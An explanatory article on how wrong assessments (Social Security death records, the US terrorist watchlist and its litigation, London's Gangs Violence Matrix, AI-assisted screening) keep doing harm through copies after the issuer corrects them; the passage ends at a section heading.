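# How errors in watchlists, screening records and AI assessments outlive their correction

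## What happens to a judgment after it leaves the organisation that made it

Organisations routinely judge people and things and keep the results. A police force lists a suspected gang member, a lender scores an applicant, a tax office marks a claim as likely fraud, a chatbot rates a research grant. An *assessment* is any such flag, score, label or written finding about a person or thing, whether produced by people, software or both. Other organisations buy assessments, receive them under data-sharing agreements or find them attached to an email, then rely on them to refuse a loan or stop a payment. When an assessment turns out to be wrong, the organisation that made it can often correct its own file quickly, but the versions in other organisations' files can go on causing harm long after the original has gone.

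A recorded death is about the simplest assessment to check, since the person concerned can show that they are alive. Gene Indenbaum of Smithtown, New York, lost his wife in August 2022. Three weeks later the Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays public pensions, told him it had recorded him as dead on the same day. The agency gave him a letter explaining the mistake, and he began contacting his bank, his card company, his health insurers and three credit-monitoring firms himself. When he filed his 2023 taxes, the Internal Revenue Service rejected the return because its records still listed him as dead. Nearly two years after the error, he was still sending out the letter, News 12 Long Island reported.

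The usual remedy for someone wrongly listed as dead is a letter to show to "banks, doctors or others", which the Social Security Administration promises to anyone whose record it has corrected (*What should I do if I am incorrectly listed as deceased*). The wrong entries spread mainly through the Death Master File, a list of reported deaths. Other federal agencies receive it directly, and the Commerce Department sells a reduced version to banks, insurers and genealogy companies.

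The Social Security Administration (SSA) sends out corrections to its death records every week, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019), although News 12 told its viewers that the agency never releases corrections. Commercial buyers must subscribe to the updates, but they face no civil or criminal penalty if they don't, and old versions of the file still exist. According to an earlier audit by the SSA's Office of the Inspector General, the complete file then cost $1,725, and monthly updates containing the corrections and deletions cost another $2,600. The auditors also reported that some buyers put the data on the internet for anyone to read for free.

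### The terms

In this story the Social Security Administration is the *issuer*, the organisation that makes an assessment and holds the original record. The bank and the tax service are *recipients*, as is anyone else outside the issuer who gets the assessment, directly or from another recipient. The recipient's version is a *copy*, even if it is only a paraphrase in a letter or a "Y" in a spreadsheet cell.

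Copies may be shared with or without an agreement. The federal agencies that receive the full death file have signed data-sharing agreements that require them to verify a death before acting on it, but someone who downloads the names from a website has signed no such agreement. An *informal channel* is a route with no agreement, log or rule governing it, such as an email attachment, a personal drive or a messaging group.

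*Formal accountability* means having legally enforceable duties to keep records, give reasons, hear appeals and submit to audit, overseen by a court or regulator. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as a relation in which a forum questions an actor, judges the answers and can impose consequences. Two organisations may hold copies of the same judgment while only one is accountable to anyone for it.

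*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced an assessment, from which evidence, when and with what confidence. A *recipient log* is the issuer's list of who received an assessment and when. A *recall*, such as the weekly correction file, is a notice or order telling holders of copies to correct or delete them. Indenbaum's letter is not a recall, because the person harmed by the error still has to find the copies and persuade each holder to correct or delete them.

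Most research on the last term, *contestable*, is about decisions made by software. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision" and make notice a precondition, since nobody can challenge a decision without knowing of it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define it as giving people enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They separate it from recourse, which concerns future decisions. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview has recourse, and can try again next year. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person contesting it thinks it is wrong.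 An explanation alone does not settle that dispute. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who understands why a lender refused her but has no way to test whether the refusal was right.

Scholars agree on little beyond this core. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found broad agreement that the purpose of contestability is to protect individuals, but disagreement about what it is. All these definitions concern a single decision by a single decision-maker, which is too narrow for an assessment that other people have copied. Indenbaum successfully challenged his record, yet could not file his taxes. An assessment is contestable in the fuller sense when the person affected can challenge it with a real chance of correcting the error wherever it has effect.

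### What a copy leaves behind

The Advisory Board's report uses an invented case to trace one error from its beginning. Mary, a Medicare patient, leaves hospital, and a clerk at the federal health insurance agency misreads her date of discharge as her date of death. The agency reports the death to Social Security, which records it without proof and suspends her pension. The entry can then go out to every subscriber.

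When a judgment leaves the organisation that made it, it first loses its supporting evidence. The clerk could have settled the question in a minute with the hospital paperwork, but the paperwork stays behind and only the conclusion is passed on, so each later holder has less to check it against. Something similar happens between firms that build on one another's AI models. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a downstream developer who cannot probe a supplier's model has to rely on the supplier's explanations to explain its own predictions, and the resulting explanations can get worse with each link in the chain.

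The judgment next loses its caveats. The death file has a special code for deaths without proof, and the seller's website warns that the file may contain inaccuracies, but a bank's system can lock an account because of an entry without passing on the code or the warning. Intelligence agencies call it "layering" when their own analysts build new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the doubts. A US Senate inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq criticised the practice, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported.

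*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises how uncertainty is lost between AI agents, programs that hand partial results to one another. An agent may rate several options almost equally, but it passes on only the one it chose, so a near-tie and a confident choice produce the same message. If a screening program flags one person at 51% confidence and another at 99%, but passes on only the word "flag", the next program cannot recover the difference. In the paper's experiments, every model tested was less overconfident when a signal of the earlier uncertainty came with the result. This is decent evidence that the loss matters, though it comes from AI agents, not clerks or banks.

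Tenant and employment screening companies often scrape criminal and eviction records from online court databases or buy them from data brokers. When a court later seals or expunges a record, it updates its own database but not these copies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Zombie Records* (2022) warns that such outdated records may illegally cost people jobs and housing; about 94% of employers and 90% of landlords run criminal background checks. The copies can also lose their dates, and a landlord who sees an undated entry has no reason to look for a newer one.

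An organisation that receives a judgment may attribute it to the sender instead of whoever made it. Mary's bank would name Social Security, whose name is on the file, as the source of her death record, although a clerk in another agency made the mistake. Copies of an error can also look like independent confirmation. If a credit bureau and an insurer both list her as dead, a cautious official may count them as two sources, although both records come from one misread form.

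Nobody has a complete list of who holds a judgment. Social Security can know which agencies it supplies, and the Commerce Department can know which customers it sells to, but neither can know whom those recipients told. Records about the people affected are even sparser. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey on what organisations record about their algorithmic systems, in which 41% of responses mentioned information about users and 9% mentioned information about other people affected by the outcomes.

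### Why an audit of the issuer misses the copies

The Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, to be wrong. *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased*, an audit published by the SSA Office of the Inspector General in June 2026, examined whether staff had followed the rules for correcting such errors. It used a random sample of 175 from the 24,219 living beneficiaries whom the agency had recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024. Staff had followed the rules in 95 cases. In 78 cases, or 45%, they had not documented why the death was added to the record or removed from it, and in two they had not updated the payment record as required.

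The finding about documentation is serious because the agency can't trace the causes of its errors without a reason on file. But the auditors checked only the agency's own files. Checking the copies held by banks and insurers was not their task. Even if all 175 files had been perfect, the auditors could not have known from them whether a tax return like Indenbaum's would go through.

Looking further would have been hard anyway, because an auditor's powers generally stop at the organisation under audit and following the copies requires the list that nobody has. Writers on AI describe the same obstacle among firms that supply one another. *Position is Power* (2025) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which each participant in a chain cannot see. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the likely reason is commercial, as suppliers keep what they know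 about risks confidential, and the business that finally uses the system, and must answer for it, may not know the risks exist.

An organisation's records can show that it passed on a correction when recipients say they never got it. Many patients are wrongly labelled as allergic to penicillin, and *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* (Nürnberg, Hörth and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which pharmacists and doctors removed the label from 54 patients. According to the hospital's records, 47 of the 54 discharge letters reported the change. Eight months later, 13 of the patients' family doctors replied to the researchers. Three said the letter had reported the change, five said it had not, and five said no letter had come. The researchers could confirm a missing note in only one hospital record, so most of the information was lost after the letters were written,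 in the post or on a desk.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

The numbers in both calculations are invented and describe no real list. Suppose an issuer screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are true targets. The system detects 90% of the targets, which gives 90 true flags and 10 misses. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Since nearly everyone is in that group, 0.1% of 999,900 people comes to about 1,000 false flags. The share of flags that are right is therefore

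90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

If a system screens a million people to find 100, catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces about 1,090 flags, of which about 8% are correct. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 9%, while cutting the false-match rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. The system is still useful to an issuer that treats a flag as a reason to look, since checking 1,090 people is far easier than checking a million. The trouble starts when the flag goes to someone who doesn't know that most flags are wrong.

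Suppose the issuer sends one of the false flags to 5 recipients, and each passes it to 3 more, so 20 copies exist. The issuer then discovers the error and sends out a correction, which succeeds at each step with probability 0.8. The second-step holders hear of the correction only through their supplier, so their copies are corrected only if both steps succeed. The probability of that for any one copy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

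| Copies | Number | Chance that each comes right | Average number still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Second step | 15 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| All | 20 | | 6.4 |

If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 copies are corrected is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If failures cluster, that chance is higher, but the average number of wrong copies is still 6.4. A complete recipient log would let the issuer write to all 20 holders itself. At the same success rate, this would cut the average to 4, but the chance of correcting every copy would stay at about 1%. Without such a log, if the issuer sent out each of the 1,000 false flags in this way and later corrected every one at the source, its own list would be clean while some 6,400 wrong copies remained in use.

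The hospital study suggests that the guess of 0.8 may well be too high. Of the 13 family doctors' records, 10 (77%) showed no penicillin allergy, but nine of those ten doctors had not known of the allergy before the correction, so they probably had no label to remove. That leaves about four practices with a label to remove, and the correction seems to have worked at one of them, though four practices are far too few to give a rate.

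The calculation also holds only if a corrected copy stays corrected. A review, *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, cites a 2026 study that followed 88 patients for a year after doctors had cleared them of a false allergy label. Fifteen were wrongly given the label again, despite an integrated electronic record system. Renee Williams, a Philadelphia woman whom Social Security had wrongly recorded as dead, said in CBS News Philadelphia's *Philadelphia woman spends months fixing Social Security error that declared her dead* that her health insurer reinstated her plan and then cancelled it again.

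### Six questions for any case

The same questions apply to a terrorist watchlist, a shop's face-recognition alert and a report written by a chatbot.

1. What was wrong? A *false match*, meaning a flag on someone whose name, face or data resembles another person's, needs a different repair from an outdated fact, a weak inference or something the software made up.
2. How did it travel? A feed under contract at least gives the issuer an address for the correction. An informal channel usually doesn't.
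3. Who acted on it? Often the harm comes from a recipient, who may have powers over the person that the issuer lacks.
4. Who could challenge it? A right of appeal against the issuer is worth little to someone who knows only that a bank has closed an account.
5. What remedy did anyone try? It may have been a letter to carry round, a correction file, a court order, a deletion or money.
6. Which copies did the remedy reach? Proof that an issuer sent a recall is not proof that anyone applied it. Only the holders' own files can settle that, and for many copies nobody has looked.

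## The US terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist holds the names, birth dates, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of people whom federal agencies know or suspect to be involved in terrorism. The FBI runs the Threat Screening Center, which keeps the list and has staff from several agencies. It was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025. The government created the list after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that one agency's suspicion would reach every official who might meet the suspect at a border, an airport or a traffic stop. Because the list is designed to be copied, any errors in it are copied too.

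The government does not publish a running total of people on the watchlist. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, counted more than a million people in January 2025, about 6,000 of them Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites press reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023.

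### How a name gets onto the list

*Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two ways a person can be nominated to the list. If the suspected terrorism has a foreign link, an intelligence or law enforcement agency sends its evidence to the National Counterterrorism Center, which stores it in a classified database called TIDE and passes the person's details to the Screening Center. If the suspected terrorism is purely domestic, only the FBI may nominate the person. The Screening Center decides whether to accept each nomination.

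The usual test for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. An official must be able to point to facts that, with sensible inferences, give grounds to suspect that the person has engaged in, prepared for or helped terrorism. Police need stronger evidence to make an arrest. The executive branch wrote the standard itself, and no statute or court ruling established it. Between 2004 and 2007, each agency nominated people under its own rules. People can be added to one part of the list, the "exceptions", without reasonable suspicion.

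| Part of the list | Test | Possible effect on a US citizen or resident |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of a specified violent kind | No flights to, from, within or over the US |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus secret criteria | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | The same as for the Selectee List |
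| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of fast-track screening; closer immigration checks for residents |

The watchlist entry is unclassified and consists of identifying details, while the evidence behind it stays in the classified database. An official who finds a possible match refers it to the Screening Center, which looks at the entry and decides how to respond.

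### Who receives it

In 2004, FBI agents nominated people by marking a box on a form for each list that might receive the name. The Screening Center then exported the entry to the selected lists. These included the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no-fly and selectee lists, which airlines consult, and a police file then called the Violent Gang and Terrorist Organizations File. The entry could also go to CLASS, which the State Department searches when someone applies for a visa or passport, and to TECS, a border-inspection database at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Two other feeds were TUSCAN, for Canada, and TACTICS, for Australia.

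Agencies now also use the watchlist to vet applicants for security clearances, transport jobs and firearms. Local police who stop a listed driver receive instructions to approach with caution, to call the Screening Center and not to tell the driver about the listing. Select foreign governments and some private organisations get watchlist data too, as the Congressional Research Service notes. (The terrorist-name alerts that companies sell to banks and lenders are a separate trade, built largely on public lists.)

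Most people on the list cannot find out that they are on it, because the government neither confirms nor denies anyone's status. There is a limited exception for US citizens and residents who have been refused boarding because they are on the No Fly List. The government keeps listings secret because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence, warn associates or work out who the informant was. If it told only unlisted people their status, anyone who asked and got no answer could infer that they were listed. Leaving a name off can also endanger lives. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, was in the classified database, but nobody had put him on the No Fly List.

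These arguments are strongest when no one has yet acted against a suspect. They are weaker once an airline has turned a traveller away at the counter, because the traveller already knows that something is wrong. They do not justify leaving a mistaken entry in another agency's database.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the form filled in backwards

In November 2004, an FBI agent named Kelley nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, to the watchlist. He did not mean to put her on the No Fly List, according to Judge William Alsup's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, written by an expert witness for Ibrahim, explains that the form required agents to mark the lists on which a person should not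 appear. Kelley filled it in the opposite way. He learned of his mistake eight years later, while giving evidence in her lawsuit.

On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from a hysterectomy and had asked for a wheelchair. The airline found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours in a cell, where paramedics had to give her medication. A DHS inspector then told her that her name was off the list. She flew the next day with an extra, bright red pass that marked her for additional screening, and went home to Malaysia after the conference.

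The Screening Center corrected its own no-fly error within about a day. But on January 3 a State Department official emailed a colleague about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including Ibrahim's. The visas were in the stack because of entries from the FBI office that dealt with gangs and terrorist organisations, and those entries contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn the reasons, the department would have had to phone the agent on each case, and agents seldom called back promptly. The officials decided to treat the mere opening of an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible.

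The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on January 31 and entered a warning in CLASS for any consular officer who later dealt with her. When the embassy in Kuala Lumpur asked why, an official replied that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she probably qualified for a visa. Nobody told Ibrahim until March, when she tried to fly back to see her very ill thesis adviser and the airline would not let her board.

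She used the complaint procedure of the time, a form sent to the TSA. Almost a year later the agency replied that where it had found that a correction was warranted, it had modified the records. It did not say whether there had been an error, whether her name was on any list or whether other agencies had corrected their copies. In 2006 the government decided that she did not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard, but did not tell her. When she applied for a visa in 2009 to attend her own court case, a consular officer refused it under the terrorism section of the immigration law and wrote "(Terrorist)" beside the section number.

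### Eight years to an order

Ibrahim sued on January 27, 2006. The trial court dismissed her claims against the federal government in 2006 and again in 2009, and the appeal court revived the case both times. The government fought the release of documents and, shortly before trial, asked for dismissal on state secrets grounds. During the five-day hearing in December 2013, it invoked secrecy so often that Alsup sent the press and public out at least ten times. On the first morning, her lawyers reported that another daughter, a US citizen due to give evidence, had been unable to board her flight in Kuala Lumpur. This was also a government mistake, and officials corrected it quickly.

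By then the government had conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat and should never have been on the No Fly List. Alsup compared Kelley's mistake to that of a surgeon who amputates the wrong digit. His ruling of January 14, 2014 rested on the fact that correcting a record at the Screening Center did not automatically delete the copies it had already exported. Bad information could remain in CLASS, for example, after the original was deleted. He wrote that it could spread through the linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away".

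He ordered the government to search all its terrorist watchlists and records, ten of them by name, for entries about Ibrahim. Officials had to delete every reference to Kelley's mistaken designations or add a statement in the same paragraph that they were wrong and that nobody should rely on them, so that readers of the error would also see the correction. By April 15, 2014, officials also had to file sworn declarations describing what they had done for each list. The order closely matched a full recall, which needs a list of holders, an instruction to each and proof that each complied.

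The order also had limits. Ibrahim did not get a visa, and as of the judgment she had not been allowed into the United States since 2005. Alsup upheld the claim of state secrets over the reasons for the 2009 and 2013 refusals, so she could not contest them. She was entitled to know which subsection of the law the officials had applied, and to ask for a waiver. He observed that some of the law's nine categories do not depend on whether the applicant is dangerous; one covers the spouses and children of inadmissible people. The order gave her no damages, though earlier cash settlements had dealt with her detention. It named the Canadian and Australian feeds but bound only the American defendants, so it could not compel a foreign government to correct its files.

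The case is weaker evidence that copies of the error survived than its fame suggests. Alsup did not identify a particular stale entry that caused a particular refusal. He found "reason to doubt" that the government had found every trace of the mistake, and he attributed the later visa refusals to separate classified information. The case does establish that in nine years neither Ibrahim nor a federal judge could find out from the government whether the copies were free of the error, and that only a court order with a deadline could settle the question. The lawyers' fees were still in dispute in January 2019, 13 years after she had sued, when a full panel of the appeal court ruled on them.

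### 1,441 private organisations

Ibrahim's order dealt with government databases. The question of private recipients came up in *Elhady v. Kable*, a suit that a group of Muslim Americans brought in Virginia in 2016. Anas Elhady, a US citizen, said border officers had held him in a freezing cell on his way back from Canada until he needed hospital treatment. He and the others believed they were on the watchlist and argued that the redress process was unconstitutional.

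Their claim that the list damaged their reputations depended partly on how widely it was shared. For years officials had said that they did not generally share it with the private sector, and in September 2018 a government lawyer told the court that the Screening Center did not work with private partners. Judge Anthony Trenga ordered a fuller answer. In early 2019 Timothy Groh, the center's deputy director, said in a written statement that 1,441 private entities had permission to access watchlist information. All had to have some connection with criminal justice, and his examples were police forces at private universities, hospital security staff and private prisons.

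Such an exact number means that someone at the FBI could list these organisations and write to them if necessary. The denial therefore probably reflected a failure to ask the right office or to disclose what was known, rather than the lack of a log. These organisations mostly look names up in an FBI system instead of keeping the whole list, so deleting a name at the source changes the result of their next search, but not any notes a security guard made after an earlier one. Nobody has shown publicly how often such notes exist or whether anyone has corrected them.

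Trenga ruled for the plaintiffs in September 2019, holding that the redress process gave too little protection against error. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed him in March 2021 and directed judgment for the government. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects, since the plaintiffs could still travel. It also held that they had not shown the public disclosure and resulting loss needed to turn damage to reputation into a constitutional claim.

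Under that reasoning, a plaintiff who wants to prove harm from the private sharing needs evidence that a particular hospital or university looked him up and acted on the result. The government will not say whether he is listed, and the recipient has no duty to tell him that it searched, so someone harmed by a copy may never find that evidence.

### Does removal end the lawsuit?

The government sometimes takes a person off the list while a lawsuit is pending and then asks the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing remains to decide. GAO reports that the Screening Center has an informal policy for people who sue after filing a redress complaint related to the watchlist. When the center learns of such a lawsuit, its redress office asks the agencies concerned to send any relevant updates within ten days, and the person may come off the list as a result.

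The case of Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, brought the practice before the Supreme Court. He says that in 2009, while he was in Sudan on business, two FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He later went to the United Arab Emirates, where, he says, the authorities imprisoned and tortured him for 106 days. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government told him he was off the list, and an official later declared that he would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information".

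In March 2024, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *FBI v. Fikre* that this was not enough. A defendant, whether a government or a private party, who stops the challenged conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. The declaration omitted the reason Fikre had been listed, so it could not rule out that the FBI would list him again for the same actions, such as attending a particular mosque or refusing to become an informant. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government need not always disclose classified information to meet the test.

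The Court let Fikre's case proceed, 11 years after he filed it, but did not decide whether the listing had been lawful or give him reasons for it. Deleting a name is no longer enough to end such a case. The government must also give some assurance that it will not relist the person, which is hard to do without saying something about the original listing. The ruling covers only the issuer's own list and does not address who else still holds a copy.

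### What the redress process corrects

Most people never sue. Travellers who think they have been wrongly stopped apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP), which replaced the old TSA form in 2007. If a complaint seems to match a watchlist entry, TRIP refers it to the Screening Center's redress unit. According to Alsup's findings, that unit works from existing records, may or may not contact the nominating agency, and does no new fieldwork. It can catch a clerical error or an outdated entry, but it will probably miss an inference that was weak from the start, because it reviews the same records.

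The Justice Department's inspector general reported in September 2007 that 38% of 105 records it examined contained errors or inconsistencies that the center's own quality checks had missed. The center had meanwhile reviewed the whole No Fly List and cut it from 71,872 records to 34,230. Of 388 redress complaints closed between January 2005 and February 2007, 13% came from people who merely resembled someone on the list, and 20% led to a removal. The center judged 45% of the records behind the complaints to be inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. The audit also found that 20 records of known or suspected terrorists had not reached the officers who were supposed to screen for them. Deletions could presumably fail to reach officers in the same way.

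GAO found that only 289 of the roughly 20,000 complaints US citizens and residents filed between December 2021 and September 2023 were related to the watchlist.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it (false match) | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less severe part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding false matches, 268 of these people were on the list, and a third of them were removed after complaining. That is a large share for a list that the agencies are supposed to review regularly. The share of wrong entries on the whole list may be smaller, because people who complain may have better grounds than those who do not, and some removals reflect changed circumstances, such as a broken tie with a suspect. Still, the removals suggest that some people stay on the list mainly because nobody has asked about them, and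 most people on it do not know to ask.

The remedy for a false match resembles the letter that Social Security gives to people it has wrongly declared dead. TRIP may issue the traveller a seven-digit number, and the TSA adds the person to a "Cleared List". This fix works only if the traveller remembers to enter the number with every airline booking. Border officers create a separate override record if the Screening Center tells them of the mistake. In both cases the original entry stays, since it properly belongs to someone else, and an extra record makes the system ignore the resemblance.

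US citizens and residents on the No Fly List can use a longer process, which the government introduced after a federal court in Oregon ruled in 2014 that the existing one was unconstitutional. Applicants can learn that they are on the list, and sometimes why, and can submit evidence in reply. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, one had moved to a less severe list and eight were still waiting. Other applicants receive a letter that may say only that the government has made any necessary changes, which is close to the wording that Alsup found inadequate in Ibrahim's case.

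GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center set deadlines for removing or changing the records of US citizens and residents in TIDE, the classified database that feeds the watchlist, and monitor whether it met them. Without deadlines, a name can be removed from the watchlist while the record in TIDE remains uncorrected. In two other recommendations, GAO asked the Screening Center to write procedures for cases where someone appeals against a decision such as a refused security clearance. These would cover getting updated evidence from the nominating agencies and then reviewing the person's status. The agencies agreed with all 24 recommendations, but 23 were still open in August 2025, five months after GAO made them.

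GAO could see the agencies' procedures and the outcomes of complaints, but it did not check whether the 88 removals reached the files of police forces, foreign governments or employers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is now unlikely to do so either. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the board published its watchlist report, with recommendations for improving the list's integrity, on January 23, 2025, and that the administration had dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members by the end of February.

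### Observers in Maine

In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent teams to Maine for an operation called Catch of the Day, and residents watched and filmed the arrests. One of them, Elinor Hilton, says an agent told her that if she kept coming, "you are going to be on a domestic terrorist watchlist", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of her complaint in *Hilton v. Noem*. She and another observer sued in February, asking the court to stop the government from collecting and sharing observers' personal data.

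Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order in March, after officials had disavowed the agents' words. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reported that he found no evidence at that stage that DHS kept a database of protesters and observers or had put the plaintiffs in one. The court then allowed the plaintiffs limited access to government documents and witnesses, covering agents on two of the 24 ICE teams.

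*Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on October 2 by Protect Democracy, the advocacy group representing the plaintiffs, describes what they say they found. An agent identified as J.C. telephoned Carlyn Williams, a Maine resident who has since joined the suit, to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. He then classified her in an ICE investigative database. The plaintiffs say that this record led border officers to detain Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, when they crossed from Canada. J.C. tried and failed to make a similar record for Hilton, but he did label other observers at her encounter, on the ground that they were "professional protestors". The public version of the motion redacts the labels he gave Williams and those observers. A DHS witness testified that threatening people with a domestic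 terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier disavowal.

This is one side's account of evidence that is partly sealed, and the government disputes the case. The route it describes is still plausible. The motion refers to records in ICM, ICE's case-management system, built by the software company Palantir, and in TECS, a border database among those Alsup ordered cleansed in 2014. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reads the court papers as showing how ICE data on individuals can feed border screening. Chen (2026), in *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*, reported that a lawyer for the protesters objected that the practice infringes their right to free speech.

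Strictly speaking, the threat to Hilton was empty, because only the FBI can nominate someone to the terrorist watchlist for purely domestic activity. But if the plaintiffs are right, a record in J.C.'s own agency's system was enough to have Williams stopped at the border, and it got there without a nomination, a reasonable-suspicion test or a review by the Screening Center. The official watchlist, for all its faults, has a gatekeeper and an auditor, while an investigative record that produces some of the same effects may have neither.

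The plaintiffs have asked the court to make the government archive Williams's records in both systems, remove the label and not restore it without an independent, lawful reason. The last condition addresses the concern in Fikre's case that the issuer may list the person again. They also want an order barring any adverse action based on information that agents collected because of the plaintiffs' protected activity. Such an order could do more than deletion, because it would also bar the defendants from using copies that nobody had found. It would be hard to enforce, because travellers sent for a second inspection do not usually learn what prompted it. The plaintiffs filed their final written arguments on the motion on October 16, 2026, according to the case timeline in Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026).

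### AI as a source of suspicion

The errors described so far began with people, but software now helps produce the leads that may result in FBI nominations to the watchlist. In November 2025 the oversight board reported that AI tools had become central to the bureau's counterterrorism work (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025, *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*). One of these tools is Clearview AI, which compares a photograph of a face with a vast collection of pictures taken from the internet. The report was also the first to disclose that the FBI uses commercially available data.

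A face search returns possible matches, and an investigator has to decide whether one of them is the right person. If a false match goes into a nomination as fact, the watchlist entry will show a name and a category, but not the other candidates or how close the match was. The redress unit would then be reviewing a file that already records the match as evidence, and it would have little reason to run the search again unless it asked the nominating agency how it identified the person.

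## London's gang list and its unofficial copies

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, began using its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. The Matrix was a spreadsheet of suspected gang members, ranked by the danger they posed or faced. As with the US watchlist, many organisations acted on it without seeing the evidence for listing someone. Unlike the watchlist, it was subject to a regulator with power over both the police and the bodies that received the list. In 2018 that regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered the Met to erase lists that officers had been keeping on their own.

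### Who was on it, and how the score worked

Under the Metropolitan Police's written threshold, a person could be put on the Matrix only if they had been identified as a gang member and reliable intelligence from more than one source corroborated it. The sources could be police, partner agencies or "community intelligence". The force defined a gang as a fairly durable, mainly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group and commit crime and violence.

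In practice, the list was run more loosely. The ICO found that the rules were unclear and that boroughs applied them inconsistently. Ffrench and Whitfield (2024) say in *Escaping the Matrix* that officers had no clear guidance on what counted as verifiable intelligence. Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST, which sued the Met over the list, so their account is a claimant's, but the ICO broadly agreed on this point.

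A formula gave each person on the list a harm score. According to the *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018) by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met, only violence counted and drug offences earned no points. Points came from violent and weapons offences and from intelligence about access to weapons, with more points for more serious ones. The total put each person in a red, amber or green band, with red for the most dangerous. Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own list and decided whom to add and remove, and the Met combined the lists every day into one for the whole city.

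The score measured how violent someone's record was. It did not test whether they belonged to a gang, because an officer had already decided that when adding their name. Some people in the green band had a harm score of zero or had never been scored. They were listed only because of whom the police believed they knew.

Victims also scored points. The Met reasonably wanted to find young people at risk and steer them away from violence, but the spreadsheet did not properly separate them from suspects. The Society for Computers and Law's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the regulator's finding that at least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang associations, and identified them that way on the Matrix. Nothing on the list showed that a person was there mainly as a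 victim. The regulator observed that many officers would miss this context, and that outside recipients would be even more likely to miss it. A housing officer, for example, could have mistaken a boy who had been stabbed twice for one of the attackers.

According to ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*, 78% of the people listed were black. MOPAC's review found that young black men were over-represented even after allowing for their greater likelihood of being victims or perpetrators of serious violence. The review could neither prove nor rule out discrimination with the data it had.

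The same review is the best evidence in the Matrix's favour. People offended less and were victims less often after they went on the list, and the improvement lasted after they came off. The Met infers that the Matrix itself reduced the risk. MOPAC was more careful and said it could not identify the reasons. Police tend to add people when their offending is at its height, so some decline would probably have followed anyway.

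### Off the list, but still on a drive

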